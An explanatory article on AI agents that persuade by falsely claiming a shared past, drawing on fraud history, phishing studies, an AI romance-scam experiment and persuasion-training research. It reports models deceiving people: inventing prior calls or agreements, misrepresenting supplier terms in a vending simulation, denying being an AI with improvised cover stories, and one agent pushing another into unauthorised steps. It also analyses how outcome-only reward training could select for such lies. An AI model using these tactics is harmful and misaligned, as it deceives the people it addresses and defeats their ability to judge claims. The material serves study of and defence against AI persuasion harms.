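# False claims of shared history by persuasive AI agents

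## What counts as a false claim of shared history

An AI agent makes a false claim of shared history when it tells someone that the two of them have spoken before, met, or already agreed on something when they have not. An AI agent is a program built around a language model, a system that learned from large amounts of text to produce more text. Unlike a plain chatbot, an agent can also send emails, make calls, look things up and place orders, often over many steps with no person approving each one. Companies use agents to sell, bargain with suppliers and raise money, and criminals use them to commit fraud. All of these uses depend on persuasion, and one way to persuade a stranger is to pretend to know them already.

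Suppose an agent sells office software for its operator, the company that deploys it and writes its instructions. The agent writes to a potential customer, a purchasing manager named Dana. Nobody on the seller's side, human or machine, has ever contacted her. The agent could open honestly with "We have not spoken before." It could instead write "Following up on our call in March, when you asked for a quote," or "How have you been?"

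The line about the call in March is a false history claim, meaning a statement that the speaker and recipient share a past contact, relationship, agreement or experience that did not occur. The recipient is whomever the agent addresses, whether a person or another agent. "How have you been?" is a hint of acquaintance, meaning wording that suggests a shared past without asserting one. Dana can ask when the March call took place, but "How have you been?" contains no comparable detail to ask about, so an agent that uses only hints never writes a sentence that anyone could show to be false.

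"Speaker" here includes the party the agent speaks for. If a human salesperson at the software company had called Dana in March, the agent could truthfully refer to "our call", even if the company only installed the agent in June. The definition does not depend on intent. The sentence is a false history claim whether the operator scripted it or the agent confused Dana with another customer. Whether it is also a lie depends on how it came about, and Dana cannot tell that from her inbox.

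### Five forms

An agent that falsely claims a shared history can invent different kinds of events. The kind of event affects the pressure on Dana and the records she would need to refute the claim.

| Form | What the agent might write | Why Dana might go along | What she would have to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier contact | "Following up on our call in March" | A conversation is already under way, and breaking it off seems rude | Call log, inbox, calendar |
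| Earlier relationship or custom | "Your team has bought from us for years" | Loyalty, and the assumption that a colleague once vetted the seller | Purchase orders, payments, supplier list |
| Earlier agreement or approval | "You approved the trial last quarter, so I only need a signature" | The duty to keep one's word | The approval itself, its terms, and who had the power to give it |
| Shared experience | "We sat at the same table at the Chicago conference" | Fellow feeling, and embarrassment at having forgotten a face | Attendance lists, if any exist, and her own memory |
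| Pretended introduction | "Sam in your finance team suggested I write" | Her trust in Sam | Sam |

The introduction fits the definition least well because the invented event involves the agent and Sam, not Dana. It still counts because the agent is claiming a connection to Dana through someone they both know.

The reasons in the third column come from the general psychology of influence. *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) bases its model of persuasive agents partly on the psychologist Robert Cialdini's principles: reciprocity, commitment and consistency, social proof, authority, liking, scarcity and unity. A claimed agreement fits commitment and consistency almost exactly. A quote that Dana supposedly asked for also draws on reciprocity, because someone appears to have gone to some trouble for her.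 Shared experience would work through liking and unity. This matching is an inference and does not show that any of the five forms influences people.

Dana has to look elsewhere to test most false sales claims, which are about the product, but she can check a false claim of shared history against her own memory because it is about something she supposedly took part in. However, a purchasing manager hears from so many sellers that failing to remember a call is poor evidence that it never took place.

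Whether a claim about custom counts as a false claim of shared history depends largely on its tense. In Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, the model bargains with suppliers by email. According to the website Claude World, Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's earlier models, told a supplier in that test that it was "a loyal customer ordering 500+ units monthly exclusively from you", although it had also bought from competitors, and won a 40% price cut. That would be a false claim about past purchases. However, the business magazine Inc. quotes an email from the same model's test that gives the same figure of 500 units a month but says "since I'd be ordering everything from you exclusively". This is an offer about future purchases. If the agent did not keep to it, the offer was a false promise, which the supplier could not have detected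 by checking past orders. The two accounts may describe different emails, or one may have misreported a promise as a statement about the past, so the case is weak evidence that an agent invented past custom.

A reminder of a real agreement can still mislead if it overstates what was agreed. *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) describes a test in which one AI agent tried to influence another. The recipient, running on a small model called Qwen3-4B, had agreed to help with a briefing document. The other agent then pressed for a step that the recipient's user had not authorised, such as releasing the document externally. In one version of the test, it added a reminder that the recipient had already agreed to help and should follow through. With the reminder, unauthorised requests by the recipient rose from 43.3% to 96.7%. The earlier agreement was real in both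 versions, but the reminder overstated what it covered. Boots concludes that a recipient has to judge separately who is writing, what evidence supports the claim, and whether anyone gave permission for this particular step. Similarly, if Dana did once approve a trial, that approval does not cover a year's contract.

A dispute over terms can come closer to outright invention. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a report by the company that runs the test, says that the later model Claude Opus 5.5 "gaslights suppliers about agreed terms". The agent and its supplier did have dealings, but the agent misrepresented what they had agreed.

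### Neighbouring tactics

Several things resemble a false claim of shared history but need to be checked differently, and a reader who treats them as the same will misread the evidence on all of them.

True personalisation, in which the agent tailors its message with facts, is the most innocent case. For example, the agent might mention a second office that Dana's firm has announced. Personalisation becomes a problem when the agent invents details. *SoK* (2025), a review of phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up money, passwords or access) written with language models, notes that a model can make up plausible details about a target when real ones are missing. It leaves open whether invented details work as well as real ones. Such details often serve as a pretext, an invented situation that gives the target a reason to comply. A pretext need not involve any shared past.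 "Your licence expires on Friday" is a pretext, and rewording it as "You told me in March that your licence expires on Friday" makes it a false history claim too.

False similarity is a false claim about the agent alone. An agent that tells Dana it grew up in her home town invents a bond with her, but it doesn't invent an event that she took part in. *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns* (Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects many examples from chatbots. When one user complained of being bored with dark romance novels, ChatGPT welcomed the user to an imaginary club of burnt-out readers whose members were "you, me" and fictional love interests. The user could not check the chatbot's reading habits against their own records.

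In impersonation, the agent poses as someone who really does share a history with the target. If it signs its email as Sam, whom Dana has known for years, her accurate memory of Sam makes the email more convincing. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026), one of the studies that test this, lists "relationship impersonation" among the tactics of its simulated attackers, whose instructions specify an identity to assume. Dana can defend herself by ringing Sam on a number she already has. Searching her files for earlier contact would only reassure her, because she would find plenty of it.

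A relationship can also be real while the identity behind it is false from the start. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, researchers built a chat agent with an invented human persona, including hobbies, family and past relationships, and had it keep up conversations with participants. When such an agent refers to something the two discussed earlier, the reference may well be accurate, but the participant is wrong about whom they discussed it with.

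The last related case, an invented history with somebody else, does not count under the definition used here. Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that it had bought from its previous distributor "for months" at certain prices. The dealings had lasted about three weeks, and the agent had produced the prices by multiplying the real ones by roughly 0.79. The agent used this false account to bargain, but the new supplier had no part in the earlier dealings and no records of its own to consult.

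### Persuasion and manipulation

Whether a false claim of shared history is just aggressive selling or something worse depends on where persuasion ends and manipulation begins. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) provides one of the early taxonomies for AI. It defines persuasion as any influence on belief or action that a person could in theory resist. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the person's decision-making. Deception is a type of manipulation that creates false beliefs.

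If the agent shows Dana that its software costs less than what she now pays, and the figures are right, that is rational persuasion. Claiming a March call that never happened is deception, even if the software is excellent and Dana is glad she bought it. El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish harm caused by the outcome of persuasion from harm caused by the process, and here Dana decided to reply because of a false claim. The hint, "How have you been?", is harder to classify. It misrepresents nothing, and people also write it out of habit, but if Dana replies because she assumes she must know the writer, it has exploited a mental shortcut. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the line between rational and manipulative persuasion is hard to hold in practice.

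Their taxonomy ranks deception among the mechanisms with the highest risk of harm, building trust and rapport in the middle, and personalisation lowest. A false claim of shared history has no entry of its own, and it can be mistaken for rapport-building or personalisation because it reads like a friendly, well-researched email. The longer list in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), which covers 42 strategies, 11 of them improper, has no separate entry for it either. The March call would probably be labelled there as false information, along with every other kind of invented fact, so counts based on these categories cannot show how many times an agent invented a shared past.

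### Memory, contact records and rewards

A language model does not by itself remember its earlier conversations. Training leaves general patterns in its weights, the numbers that determine its output. During a conversation, the model also draws on the text that the surrounding software gives it, called the context window. Vonschallen and colleagues call the first source embedded knowledge and the second situated knowledge. Most of an agent's information about Dana in particular will be situated: the operator's instructions, what she writes during the exchange, and whatever the software fetches from the web or a database.

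An agent can refer correctly to a call in March only if someone stored an account of the call and the software puts that account into the context window at the right moment. For example, the romance-scam agent in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* received the last 20 messages of the chat each time it wrote, and had a separate memory module. Anthropic gave Claudius, an agent that ran a small shop, a tool for setting itself reminders. Businesses often also keep a contact record, a log of messages, calls, meetings and orders that anyone can use to check a claim about the past.

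The record may be in the context window, showing no call to Dana. It may exist but the software fails to fetch it, or there may be no record at all. The difference matters for judging the agent. Andon Labs uses a similar distinction for prices. Because models often misremember prices, the company counts a false statement about one as a lie only if the true figure was in the context window at the time, or if the model's written reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. By the same standard, the March opening is a lie if the agent had Dana's empty record in its context window, and less clearly a lie if it had no record to check.

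An agent with no real history to draw on may invent some. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (2026), a study of simulated email traffic, includes one phishing email written with access to recent messages and another written without it. In the first, the model continued an existing thread and thanked the recipient for his note. In the second, it attached a report "we discussed last week". The model's task was to deceive, so the invented discussion was not a memory error. Two emails cannot establish how often this happens.

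Many developers train a model further after it has learned from text, using reinforcement learning (RL). The model makes an attempt, the attempt earns a score called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the weights so that outputs with higher rewards become more likely. Wei and colleagues did this with a courtroom game based on old London criminal trials. One model played the prosecutor and sent three messages; a second played a juror and reported after each message how probable it now thought a conviction, from 0 to 1. The reward was in essence

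reward = final belief − starting belief,

plus a small bonus for correct formatting. A prosecutor who moved the juror from 0.1 to 0.8 earned 0.7, whether it cited evidence from the file or invented a witness. This is an outcome-only reward: it counts whether the recipient was moved and ignores how.

An operator could train the software seller in the same way, with a reward of 1 whenever a purchasing manager books a demonstration and 0 otherwise. The three openings to Dana would then be rewarded only for the bookings they produced. If the opening about the March call produced more bookings than the others, training would make it more common, though nobody had asked for it.

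An agent could come to write to Dana about a call that never took place in three ways. People may direct it to, through its instructions or a script. Training may have reinforced the habit because such messages earned more reward than honest ones. Or the agent may produce a false memory that it does not mark as false, which researchers call confabulation.

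## The view that people direct it

When an agent mentions a call in March that never happened, the simplest explanation is that somebody told it to. People claimed false acquaintance to get money long before language models existed, and the lie is easy to script. On this view, the operator supplies the lie, either by writing it into the instructions or by ordering a type of campaign that has always included it, and the agent only delivers it faster and in better English.

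### Frauds that rest on a pretended past

Telephone sellers of office supplies have used the tactic for decades. In *Avoiding Office Supply Scams* (2000), the US Federal Trade Commission described a "pretender" who calls an office and poses as its regular or previous supplier of toner or copier paper. If the office believes that the goods and prices are the same as before, nobody asks about them. If someone does ask, the caller says, "We've supplied you in the past, but it's been a while." The claim of past business is false, and "it's been a while" gives the listener a reason for not remembering it.

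Some callers get the same result with a hint. The Kentucky Attorney General gives the example of a caller who offered an office manager surplus stock at last year's prices. "Last year" suggested an earlier sale, so the manager assumed the caller was the firm's usual copier supplier. The supplies were of poor quality and very expensive.

A phony invoice is harder to refute because the seller creates the record that the office would consult. As the FTC described it, the caller first gets an employee's name, perhaps by saying that the accounting department has lost track of who should receive an order. Goods that nobody ordered then arrive, followed about a week later by an invoice that charges up to ten times the normal price and names that employee as the authorised buyer. By then the office may have used the goods, and many people wrongly think that this obliges them to pay. If the office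 protests, the seller may insist that it has a recording of the order. *Small Businesses Targeted by Scams*, an article from the Connecticut business association CBIA, describes a variation in which, the FTC alleged, a company called Telstar Consulting passed off an extra shipment as a "backorder" from an order the customer had already paid for.

The FTC announced settlements with two groups of Maryland companies. One group "falsely claimed to have done business with the office before", sent "free" light bulbs or cleaning products, and then billed for them at well over the retail price. The judgment came to more than $6.2 million. The other group's telemarketers called to "verify" a previous order, and its companies faced a judgment of $58 million. A reader who commented under the announcement described a caller who claimed earlier business and cited someone who had since left the firm. The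 reader asked for a copy of the contract. Staff turnover helps such callers because nobody still at the firm can say what a former colleague agreed to.

Email made it easier to fake a shared history. Email programs put "Re:" in front of the subject when someone replies, so a spammer who types it on a first message makes that message look like part of an earlier exchange. In 2003 FTC staff examined a random sample of 1,000 unsolicited commercial emails. A third had signs of a false "From" line, and 46% of those pretended to come from someone with a personal relationship with the recipient. Misleading subject lines appeared on 22% of the messages, and 42% of those also implied such a relationship. So roughly 15% of all the messages implied a personal relationship in the "From" line and 9% in the subject line, with an unknown overlap. According to the FTC's *False Claims in Spam*, those "From"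 lines usually gave only a first name, as if the sender were already in the recipient's address book. A first name alone only hints at acquaintance. Nearly half the sample came from people who had forwarded their spam to the FTC, and the agency warned that such people may not receive or report a typical mix.

A costlier fraud uses a real shared history. A criminal breaks into a supplier's mailbox, waits until a payment is due, then impersonates the supplier by replying in the genuine thread with new bank details. The earlier messages are real, so checking them only reassures the customer. The FBI classes this as business email compromise. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the bureau's internet crime centre, puts losses from that category at $3.05 billion across 24,768 complaints, or about $123,000 each. The category also includes other tricks, such as faked orders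 from a chief executive, and the total does not show how much was lost through hijacked threads.

In the family-emergency call, the target supplies the history. A distressed voice says "Grandma, it's me" and waits. Once she asks "Tom?", the caller can pose as Tom and draw on twenty years of shared memories without inventing any. Voice cloning, in which software imitates a particular person's speech, removes the need for her to guess. The trade news site PPC Land, reporting on the FBI's figures, put claimed losses from such distress scams at more than $5 million in 2025. Listeners may not notice that a voice is AI-generated. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22 people correctly sorted AI from human scam voices only 37.5% of the time, although none of those voices imitated anyone the listeners knew.

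The FBI attached an AI label to 22,364 complaints across all crime types, with $893 million in losses, about 4% of the year's total. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), a security news report, calls this figure a minimum, which seems right, since victims can report AI only if they noticed it. But nobody has counted how many of these complaints involved false claims of shared history. The history of these frauds shows that criminals and dishonest sellers used the tactic, knew why it worked, and had every reason to automate it with AI, but it does not show that they have done so.

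### What a friend's name was worth

*Social Phishing* (Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues, 2007) describes a 2005 experiment on how much more effective a fraud becomes when it appears to come from an acquaintance. The researchers collected information about friendships from social network sites and matched it against Indiana University's address book. They then sent students aged 18 to 24 an email that appeared to come from a friend. The email linked to a site that asked for the student's university username and password, though the site's address clearly did not belong to the university. The researchers checked each password against the university's login system, without storing it, to tell real passwords from joke entries. A control group received the same message from an invented person with a university email address.

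Of the students who got a message that appeared to come from a friend, 72% gave up a working password, compared with 16% of those who got one from a stranger. Hoffman (2007), who blogged about the paper when it was new, gives the counts as 349 of 487 and 15 of 94. The gap was widest among science students. Of these, 77 of 96 fell for the message that appeared to come from a friend, and none of 17 fell for the stranger's.

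The comparison probably understates the difference between a friend and a complete outsider, because the stranger's university address may have earned some trust. On the other hand, the researchers had picked students who disclosed a lot about themselves online, and a purchasing manager like Dana may respond differently from a 20-year-old opening a message from a roommate. Jagatic and colleagues also ran a version in which the message seemed to have passed through a group of friends, but a coding error sent it back to its supposed author. Even so, 53% of 260 targets entered their passwords. That result is weak evidence about groups of friends, but it suggests that the messages got little scrutiny.

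After the experiment, the researchers told everyone about it and opened a blog for comments. The blog drew 440 posts in three days, but nobody who posted admitted to having been fooled. This bears on the loss figures above, because fraud statistics that rely on victims coming forward are likely to miss many of them.

The friendships in the experiment were real, which limits what it shows about false history. It shows what a fraudster gains by using a friend's name. It did not test Dana's situation, in which a stranger claims a friendship or a phone call that the recipient cannot remember. Whether such a claim also raises compliance is a separate question with its own evidence.

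### Scripts in the scam compounds

The best evidence that people direct AI to deceive comes from romance-baiting, a fraud in which a stranger befriends the victim over weeks of text messages and then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gilad Gressel and colleagues spent 2022 to 2025 interviewing 145 people who had worked inside these operations in Southeast Asia. Of these, 115 had held low-level jobs, and most of that group were survivors of human trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers also interviewed five victims. For safety, they took detailed notes instead of making recordings.

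They divide the fraud into stages that they call Hook, Line and Sinker. In the Hook, workers send openers to large numbers of people, often pretending to have the wrong number, with messages such as "Hey, are we meeting now?" The message implies an arrangement that the recipient has forgotten. This hint of a shared past only has to last until the recipient replies. The worker then pretends to discover the mistake, apologises and goes on chatting.

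The Line stage takes weeks or months. Workers write to the victim every day, ask about meals and sleep, mirror the victim's interests, and play a character, usually wealthy and self-made, with a made-up life story. They drop people who seem poor or sceptical. Once a victim trusts the character, the worker hands the conversation to a senior specialist for the Sinker stage. The specialist shows the victim small gains on a fake trading platform, sometimes allows real withdrawals, and presses for larger deposits until the victim's money runs out. In one Myanmar division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff worked only on the Hook and Line stages.

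Almost all of this followed written instructions. One survivor from Myanmar recalled "scripted dialogues" and said "we just had to copy and paste". Managers wrote the playbooks, set quotas and punished people who missed them.

People in the same chain of command also used AI. From late 2024 the researchers asked specifically about it, and all 34 insiders interviewed in that period said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. Thirty said they reached it through VPNs, which hide a user's location. The insiders used it to polish their English, translate, and draft replies from a victim's pasted chat history. Fewer than 35% reported newer practices, such as having a model write many variations on the wrong-number greeting or using libraries of successful prompts that managers passed around. No insider described a fraud that ran from start to finish without people. They said the main reason was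 that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for the model.

This is about as good as evidence gets for the view that people direct the tactic. Operators work from scripts, and managers circulate prompts so that a model will produce more of what the scripts require. But the insiders described AI that helped a person type. It took an experiment to test whether an agent would carry out such a script on its own, and how well.

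### A week of texting

Gressel and colleagues recruited volunteers from a university community for what they described as a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer was to text two partners over WhatsApp for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers did not know one partner was an AI agent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, wrote the agent's messages, while OpenAI's GPT-4o handled summaries and management. Extra software broke the agent's replies into short bursts, added typos and delayed each answer as if someone were typing. Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished.

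Both partners followed an agenda modelled on scammers' playbooks. On the fourth day, the agent pretended to be ill to draw sympathy. On the fifth, it said it was helping a friend improve a productivity app, which was a pretext for asking the volunteer to install and review the app on the seventh day. The human partner made a similar request about a puzzle game.

| Measure | AI agent | Human partner |
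|---|---|---|
| Average trust score (scale of 1 to 5) | 3.78 | 3.31 |
| Volunteers who installed the app | 46% | 18% |

*AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (Greenberg, 2026), a WIRED report on the study, gives the trust scores. The differences in overall trust (p = 0.007) and emotional trust were statistically significant. The agent's lead in perceived reliability was not (p = 0.076). Volunteers sent the agent 70% to 80% of their messages, and one said that it "made me feel heard and understood".

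These figures are limited evidence because they come from only 22 volunteers, so 46% against 18% means ten people against four. The agent and the human partner also asked for different things, and the agent attached a personal story to its app. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* describes the human partners as university recruits with six hours of training, who lacked a real scammer's months of practice and fear of punishment, although Greenberg writes that the researchers called their human partner an expert in romance scams. Nobody lost money, and the instructions required the volunteers to keep talking. The experiment supports the modest conclusion that an agent can follow a scammer's script for a week and keep most people's trust. It is weaker evidence that an agent does this better than a professional scammer.

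The agent also had no need to claim a false history, because by the seventh day it could refer to a week of real conversations. A human fraudster invents a past because building a real one takes weeks of work. If an agent can chat with thousands of people at little cost, its operator may prefer a real exchange under a false name, since no contact record will contradict it. Proponents of this view tend to overlook the possibility that cheap AI could make the claim about the March call less attractive to criminals, at least to patient ones.

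### Emails to authors

Recent frauds against writers combine human direction and machine invention in the same message. *How Those Personalized Generative AI Scam Emails Are Built* (Strauss, 2026) reproduces an email from September 2026 that pretended to come from an editor at HarperCollins. The sender had forgotten to fill in the template, so the email praised the way the author brought together "[specific theme, emotional element, or standout aspect of the book]". It also mentioned an editorial review that had captured the team's attention. Whoever prepared the template had decided, before knowing which book it would be used for, to claim that the editor had read it. This claim concerns the editor and a manuscript, so it is false personalisation and not shared history, but a template could just as easily include a false claim of shared history, such as "Following up on our call in [month]".

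Strauss also noticed stock phrases in the template that she often sees in AI-written solicitations. A model may therefore have written the template too, including the pretence of having read the book. In a second email, from May 2026, the scammer pasted in the model's entire output, including its advice. A person had plainly set up this fraud, but the model was supplying the strategy. Its output classed the author as "Warm / Cooperatively Engaged", placed the exchange in its third phase, and gave reasons for not yet including a payment link in the reply.

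*Digging into an AI-enabled author scam* (Poldrack, 2026) describes a smoother approach. On 6 October 2026, the psychologist Russ Poldrack received an email under the name of David Epstein, a bestselling nonfiction author, praising one of Poldrack's books. Poldrack replied sincerely. The next email responded to his points, and by the one after that he was fairly sure that a model was writing. Epstein's office confirmed that the messages were not from him and said that many other authors had received similar ones. Poldrack then kept the conversation going to find out what the sender wanted. When he asked Claude to examine the emails, it pointed to the greeting "Hi Poldrack", which looked like a template filling in a name field, and to replies that all followed the same pattern of flattery, his own points repeated back to him, and one open question.

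Poldrack calls the campaign LLM-driven, meaning that a large language model ran it. Claude's assessment left open the possibility that a person was using a model to write every message. Recipients cannot tell the two apart, so even a large collection of false claims from their inboxes could not show how many a person had asked for.

### Law and access control

If people direct the lie, the remedy is to punish those people and keep the tools away from them.

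US law already covers much of what a dishonest salesperson might say to Dana. The FTC's Telemarketing Sales Rule forbids telephone sellers to misrepresent their affiliation with anyone, or to make false or misleading statements to get a person to pay. When the FTC published its guide in 2000, the rule protected businesses mainly in sales of non-durable office and cleaning supplies, the goods the pretender usually sells. The FTC amended the rule in 2024 so that its bans on misrepresentation cover sales calls to businesses in general. A voice agent that sold Dana software by citing a March call that never happened would put its operator at legal risk under the current rule.

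The FTC first used its general power against deception to police email. *Prepared Statement of the Federal Trade Commission* describes the agency's case against the spammer Brian Westby as the first to treat a misleading subject line as deceptive in itself, because it tricked people into opening messages they would otherwise have ignored. The settlement barred Westby and a co-defendant from using deceptive subject lines and required them to pay $112,500. Congress then passed the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, which remains in force. It prohibits subject lines on commercial email that would be likely to mislead a reasonable recipient about a material fact concerning the message's contents. "Re: our call in March", on a sales pitch to a stranger, would probably violate this rule. If the false call appears only in the body of the email, the subject-line provision does not apply and the FTC has to rely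 on the general ban on deceptive practices. Liability for the subject line normally depends on what the sender knew or should have known, but the FTC can obtain an order to stop without proving knowledge. That exception could matter when an agent writes its own subject lines and the operator never reads them.

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a choice they would not otherwise have made, and if that choice causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. An agent that persuades someone to hand over their savings meets that standard, but Dana's loss of half an hour to a product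 demonstration probably doesn't. The word "purposefully" also fits a scripted lie better than one nobody planned. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

These rules work best against a company that can be found and has something to lose. Gressel and colleagues identified more than 500 suspected scam compounds, and cite an estimate that the authorities catch fewer than 0.05% of the perpetrators. Even in the Maryland supply cases, where the FTC knew whom to sue, the court suspended most of the judgments against individuals.

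Access control means that model providers refuse to serve fraudsters. Anthropic told Greenberg that its policies forbid both scams and posing as a human, that it has added systems to detect fraud since the study, and that its later model Claude Opus 5 responded appropriately in 97% of simulated romance-scam conversations. The researchers answered that this figure probably covers conversations that include the request for money, whereas their agent only made friends. Making friends is hard to prohibit, and in the researchers' own tests, commercial content filters correctly flagged none of the romance-baiting dialogues. A provider can close an account, but 30 of the 34 insiders were already using VPNs to get around restrictions, and a criminal can run an open-weight model without going through a provider.

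### When nobody asked for the lie

The view fully explains a scripted lie, as it would if Dana's seller had written "mention our call in March" into the agent's instructions. It explains less when operators give looser instructions, as many do.

Gressel and colleagues gave their agent a false identity and told it to deny being an AI if anyone asked. When one volunteer asked the agent whether it was using AI to answer, it replied that it was typing in between work projects, and the volunteer believed it. According to Greenberg, the agent also invented convincing cover stories for slips that might have exposed it. People ordered the deception, but the model improvised at least some of the details. The same is true of the simulated phishing email that mentioned a report "we discussed last week." The task called for deception, but an invented discussion was only one way to carry it out.

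A defender of the view can reasonably say that whoever orders a deception has directed any lies told in carrying it out. That principle is sound for assigning blame, but it doesn't explain why the model invented a shared past instead of an expiring licence or an angry boss. An operator who wanted to prevent the first kind of lie but not the others would need to know why.

The same instructions can also produce different behavior in different models. In the original study, the researchers put the agent's instructions into GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 and asked each, in five different ways, whether it was an AI. None ever admitted it. In the summer 2026 repeat that Greenberg describes, Gemini 3.1 Pro still never admitted it, but ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 did when the questioner called the deception unethical and demanded the truth. When the questioner simply asked whether it was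 a bot or an AI, ChatGPT admitted it in fewer than half of the conversations and Claude in none. The operator wanted the same lie in every case, so the way developers had trained each model mattered too. These tests concerned a false identity, and nobody has published the same comparison for false claims of earlier contact.

The view is hardest to defend when the operator wanted an honest business result. Andon Labs' vending-machine test did not involve running a fraud, yet Claude Opus 5.5 misrepresented agreed terms in it. "Direct" could be stretched to cover any operator who sets a sales target and does not check how the agent meets it, but that would only identify who should have caught the lie, not explain where it came from. The tactic's long human history partly supports the view, because it gave operators examples to copy. But it also left many pushy sales emails and fraudulent letters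 in the text from which models learn, so an agent may use the tactic without an operator's direction.

The remedy, a ban on ordering false claims, has the same weakness. It gives Dana's seller no reason to change the agent's instructions, because they never mentioned March. If the agent had learned the line about March by being rewarded for booking demonstrations, the seller might first hear of it from Dana.

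## The view that training for persuasion produces it

The software seller's agent could write the line about March without being asked to. If emails that falsely mention an earlier call win more bookings than honest ones, training that rewards only bookings will teach the agent to write more of the false ones, even if the seller tells it to be honest.

This requires only variation and selection. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same instructions produce different emails. Salespeople often write "as we discussed", usually truthfully, and a model that learned from their emails will sometimes write it to a stranger. The agent does not have to plan a deception or be able to tell that the discussion never happened. Wei and colleagues, whose courtroom game is the closest experiment to this, write that unless developers intervene, training that involves persuasion is "likely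 to naturally lead to large increases" in the use of improper strategies.

### Why the lie might be about a shared past

A claimed shared past is easy to produce and suits almost any recipient, and both features would help it spread in training. A discount costs the seller money, and an honest comparison with the software Dana now uses takes research, but "Following up on our call in March" takes only seven words. Nearly every purchasing manager took some calls in March, whereas a false claim about the product has to fit the product, and flattery has to fit the person. Each training update averages over many recipients, so a line that works a little on everyone has an advantage over one that works very well on a few.

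Dana would also find the claim hard to disprove during the conversation. She would have to search her call log, and even an empty log might only mean that a colleague took the call. If she works out a week later that the claim was false, the booking has already earned its reward of 1, and an outcome-only reward has no mechanism for revoking it.

This argument also applies to many other lies. An invented deadline or a made-up offer from a rival is just as easy to produce, adaptable and hard to check on the spot. The made-up offer may even be safer for the agent, because Dana can check a claim about March against her memory but not a claim about the rival's prices. So the argument gives a reason to expect fabrication from outcome-only training, but the kind of fabrication depends on what the recipients in training find convincing. A false shared history should work best in a cold email, where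 the recipient mainly wonders who is writing and why. In haggling over a price, an invented rival offer probably works better.

Current training may favor false claims of shared history because researchers usually have a second language model play the recipient, since real customers are slow and expensive. Unless the developers wrote a call log for the model playing Dana, its context window begins with the agent's email, and it has no record of March to check the agent's account against. A model playing a polite purchasing manager might well answer as if the call had taken place. An agent could therefore learn in simulation that false claims of this kind work, even if they work much less well on people.

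### The arithmetic of a small advantage

Developers rarely let a model pursue reward without restraint, because it may end up writing strange text that happens to score well. They usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Training then tries to maximise

average reward − β × distance from the original model.

The distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(new probability ÷ old probability) over the text that the new model writes. The number β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. A large β keeps the model close to its old habits, and a small β lets the reward dominate. Setting the derivative of this expression to zero, while requiring that all the probabilities add up to 1, gives the best possible solution:

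new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". To use the formula, one works out the right-hand side for each kind of email and divides each result by their total.

Suppose that before training the agent opens honestly in 98% of its emails, mentions the false March call in 1%, and hints at a shared history by asking "How have you been?" in 1%. Honest openings win a booking 10% of the time, the false call 14% and the hint 13%. These numbers are illustrative and have not been measured. Let β be 0.01. Only differences in reward affect the result, so the honest opening can be the baseline. The false call earns 0.04 more than the baseline. Dividing that by β gives 4, and e⁴ is about 55. The hint earns 0.03 more, which gives e³, or about 20.

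| Opening | Share before | Bookings | Old share × advantage | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 98% | 10% | 0.98 × 1 = 0.98 | 57% |
| False call in March | 1% | 14% | 0.01 × 54.6 = 0.55 | 32% |
| "How have you been?" | 1% | 13% | 0.01 × 20.1 = 0.20 | 12% |

(The last column adds up to 101% because of rounding.)

Because emails that falsely claim a shared history get four more bookings per hundred, training has taken them from rare to about a third of the agent's output. The overall booking rate has risen from 10.1% to 11.6%. A sales director would be pleased with that increase and would have no particular reason to start reading the emails.

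The result is very sensitive to β. At β = 0.1, the false call would grow only from 1% to 1.5% of emails, and at β = 0.005 it would make up over 86% of them. The result also depends entirely on the assumption that the false call works. If purchasing managers resented it and booked only 9% of the time, training for persuasion would shrink its share to about 0.3%. Because the formula multiplies the old probability, an opening that the model never wrote before training will not appear afterwards.

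Actual training also falls short of the formula's end point, partly because single bookings are a noisy signal. Telling a 14% success rate from a 10% one with reasonable confidence takes roughly 1,000 emails of each kind. If only one email in a hundred mentions the call, getting 1,000 that do takes about 100,000 practice emails. Few companies could send that many to real purchasing managers, but emailing simulated ones costs little. This is another reason to think the tactic, if training does produce it, would first spread in emails to simulated recipients.

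### A prosecutor with instructions to be honest

Wei and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, to play the prosecutor in their courtroom game. Each trial came with a fixed list of evidence, so any witness or document not on the list was invented. The researchers trained the models on 1,121 trials and tested them on another 100. A larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, played the juror. The neutral juror started with a 50% belief in the defendant's guilt, while the stubborn juror started at 10% and was instructed to demand overwhelming proof.

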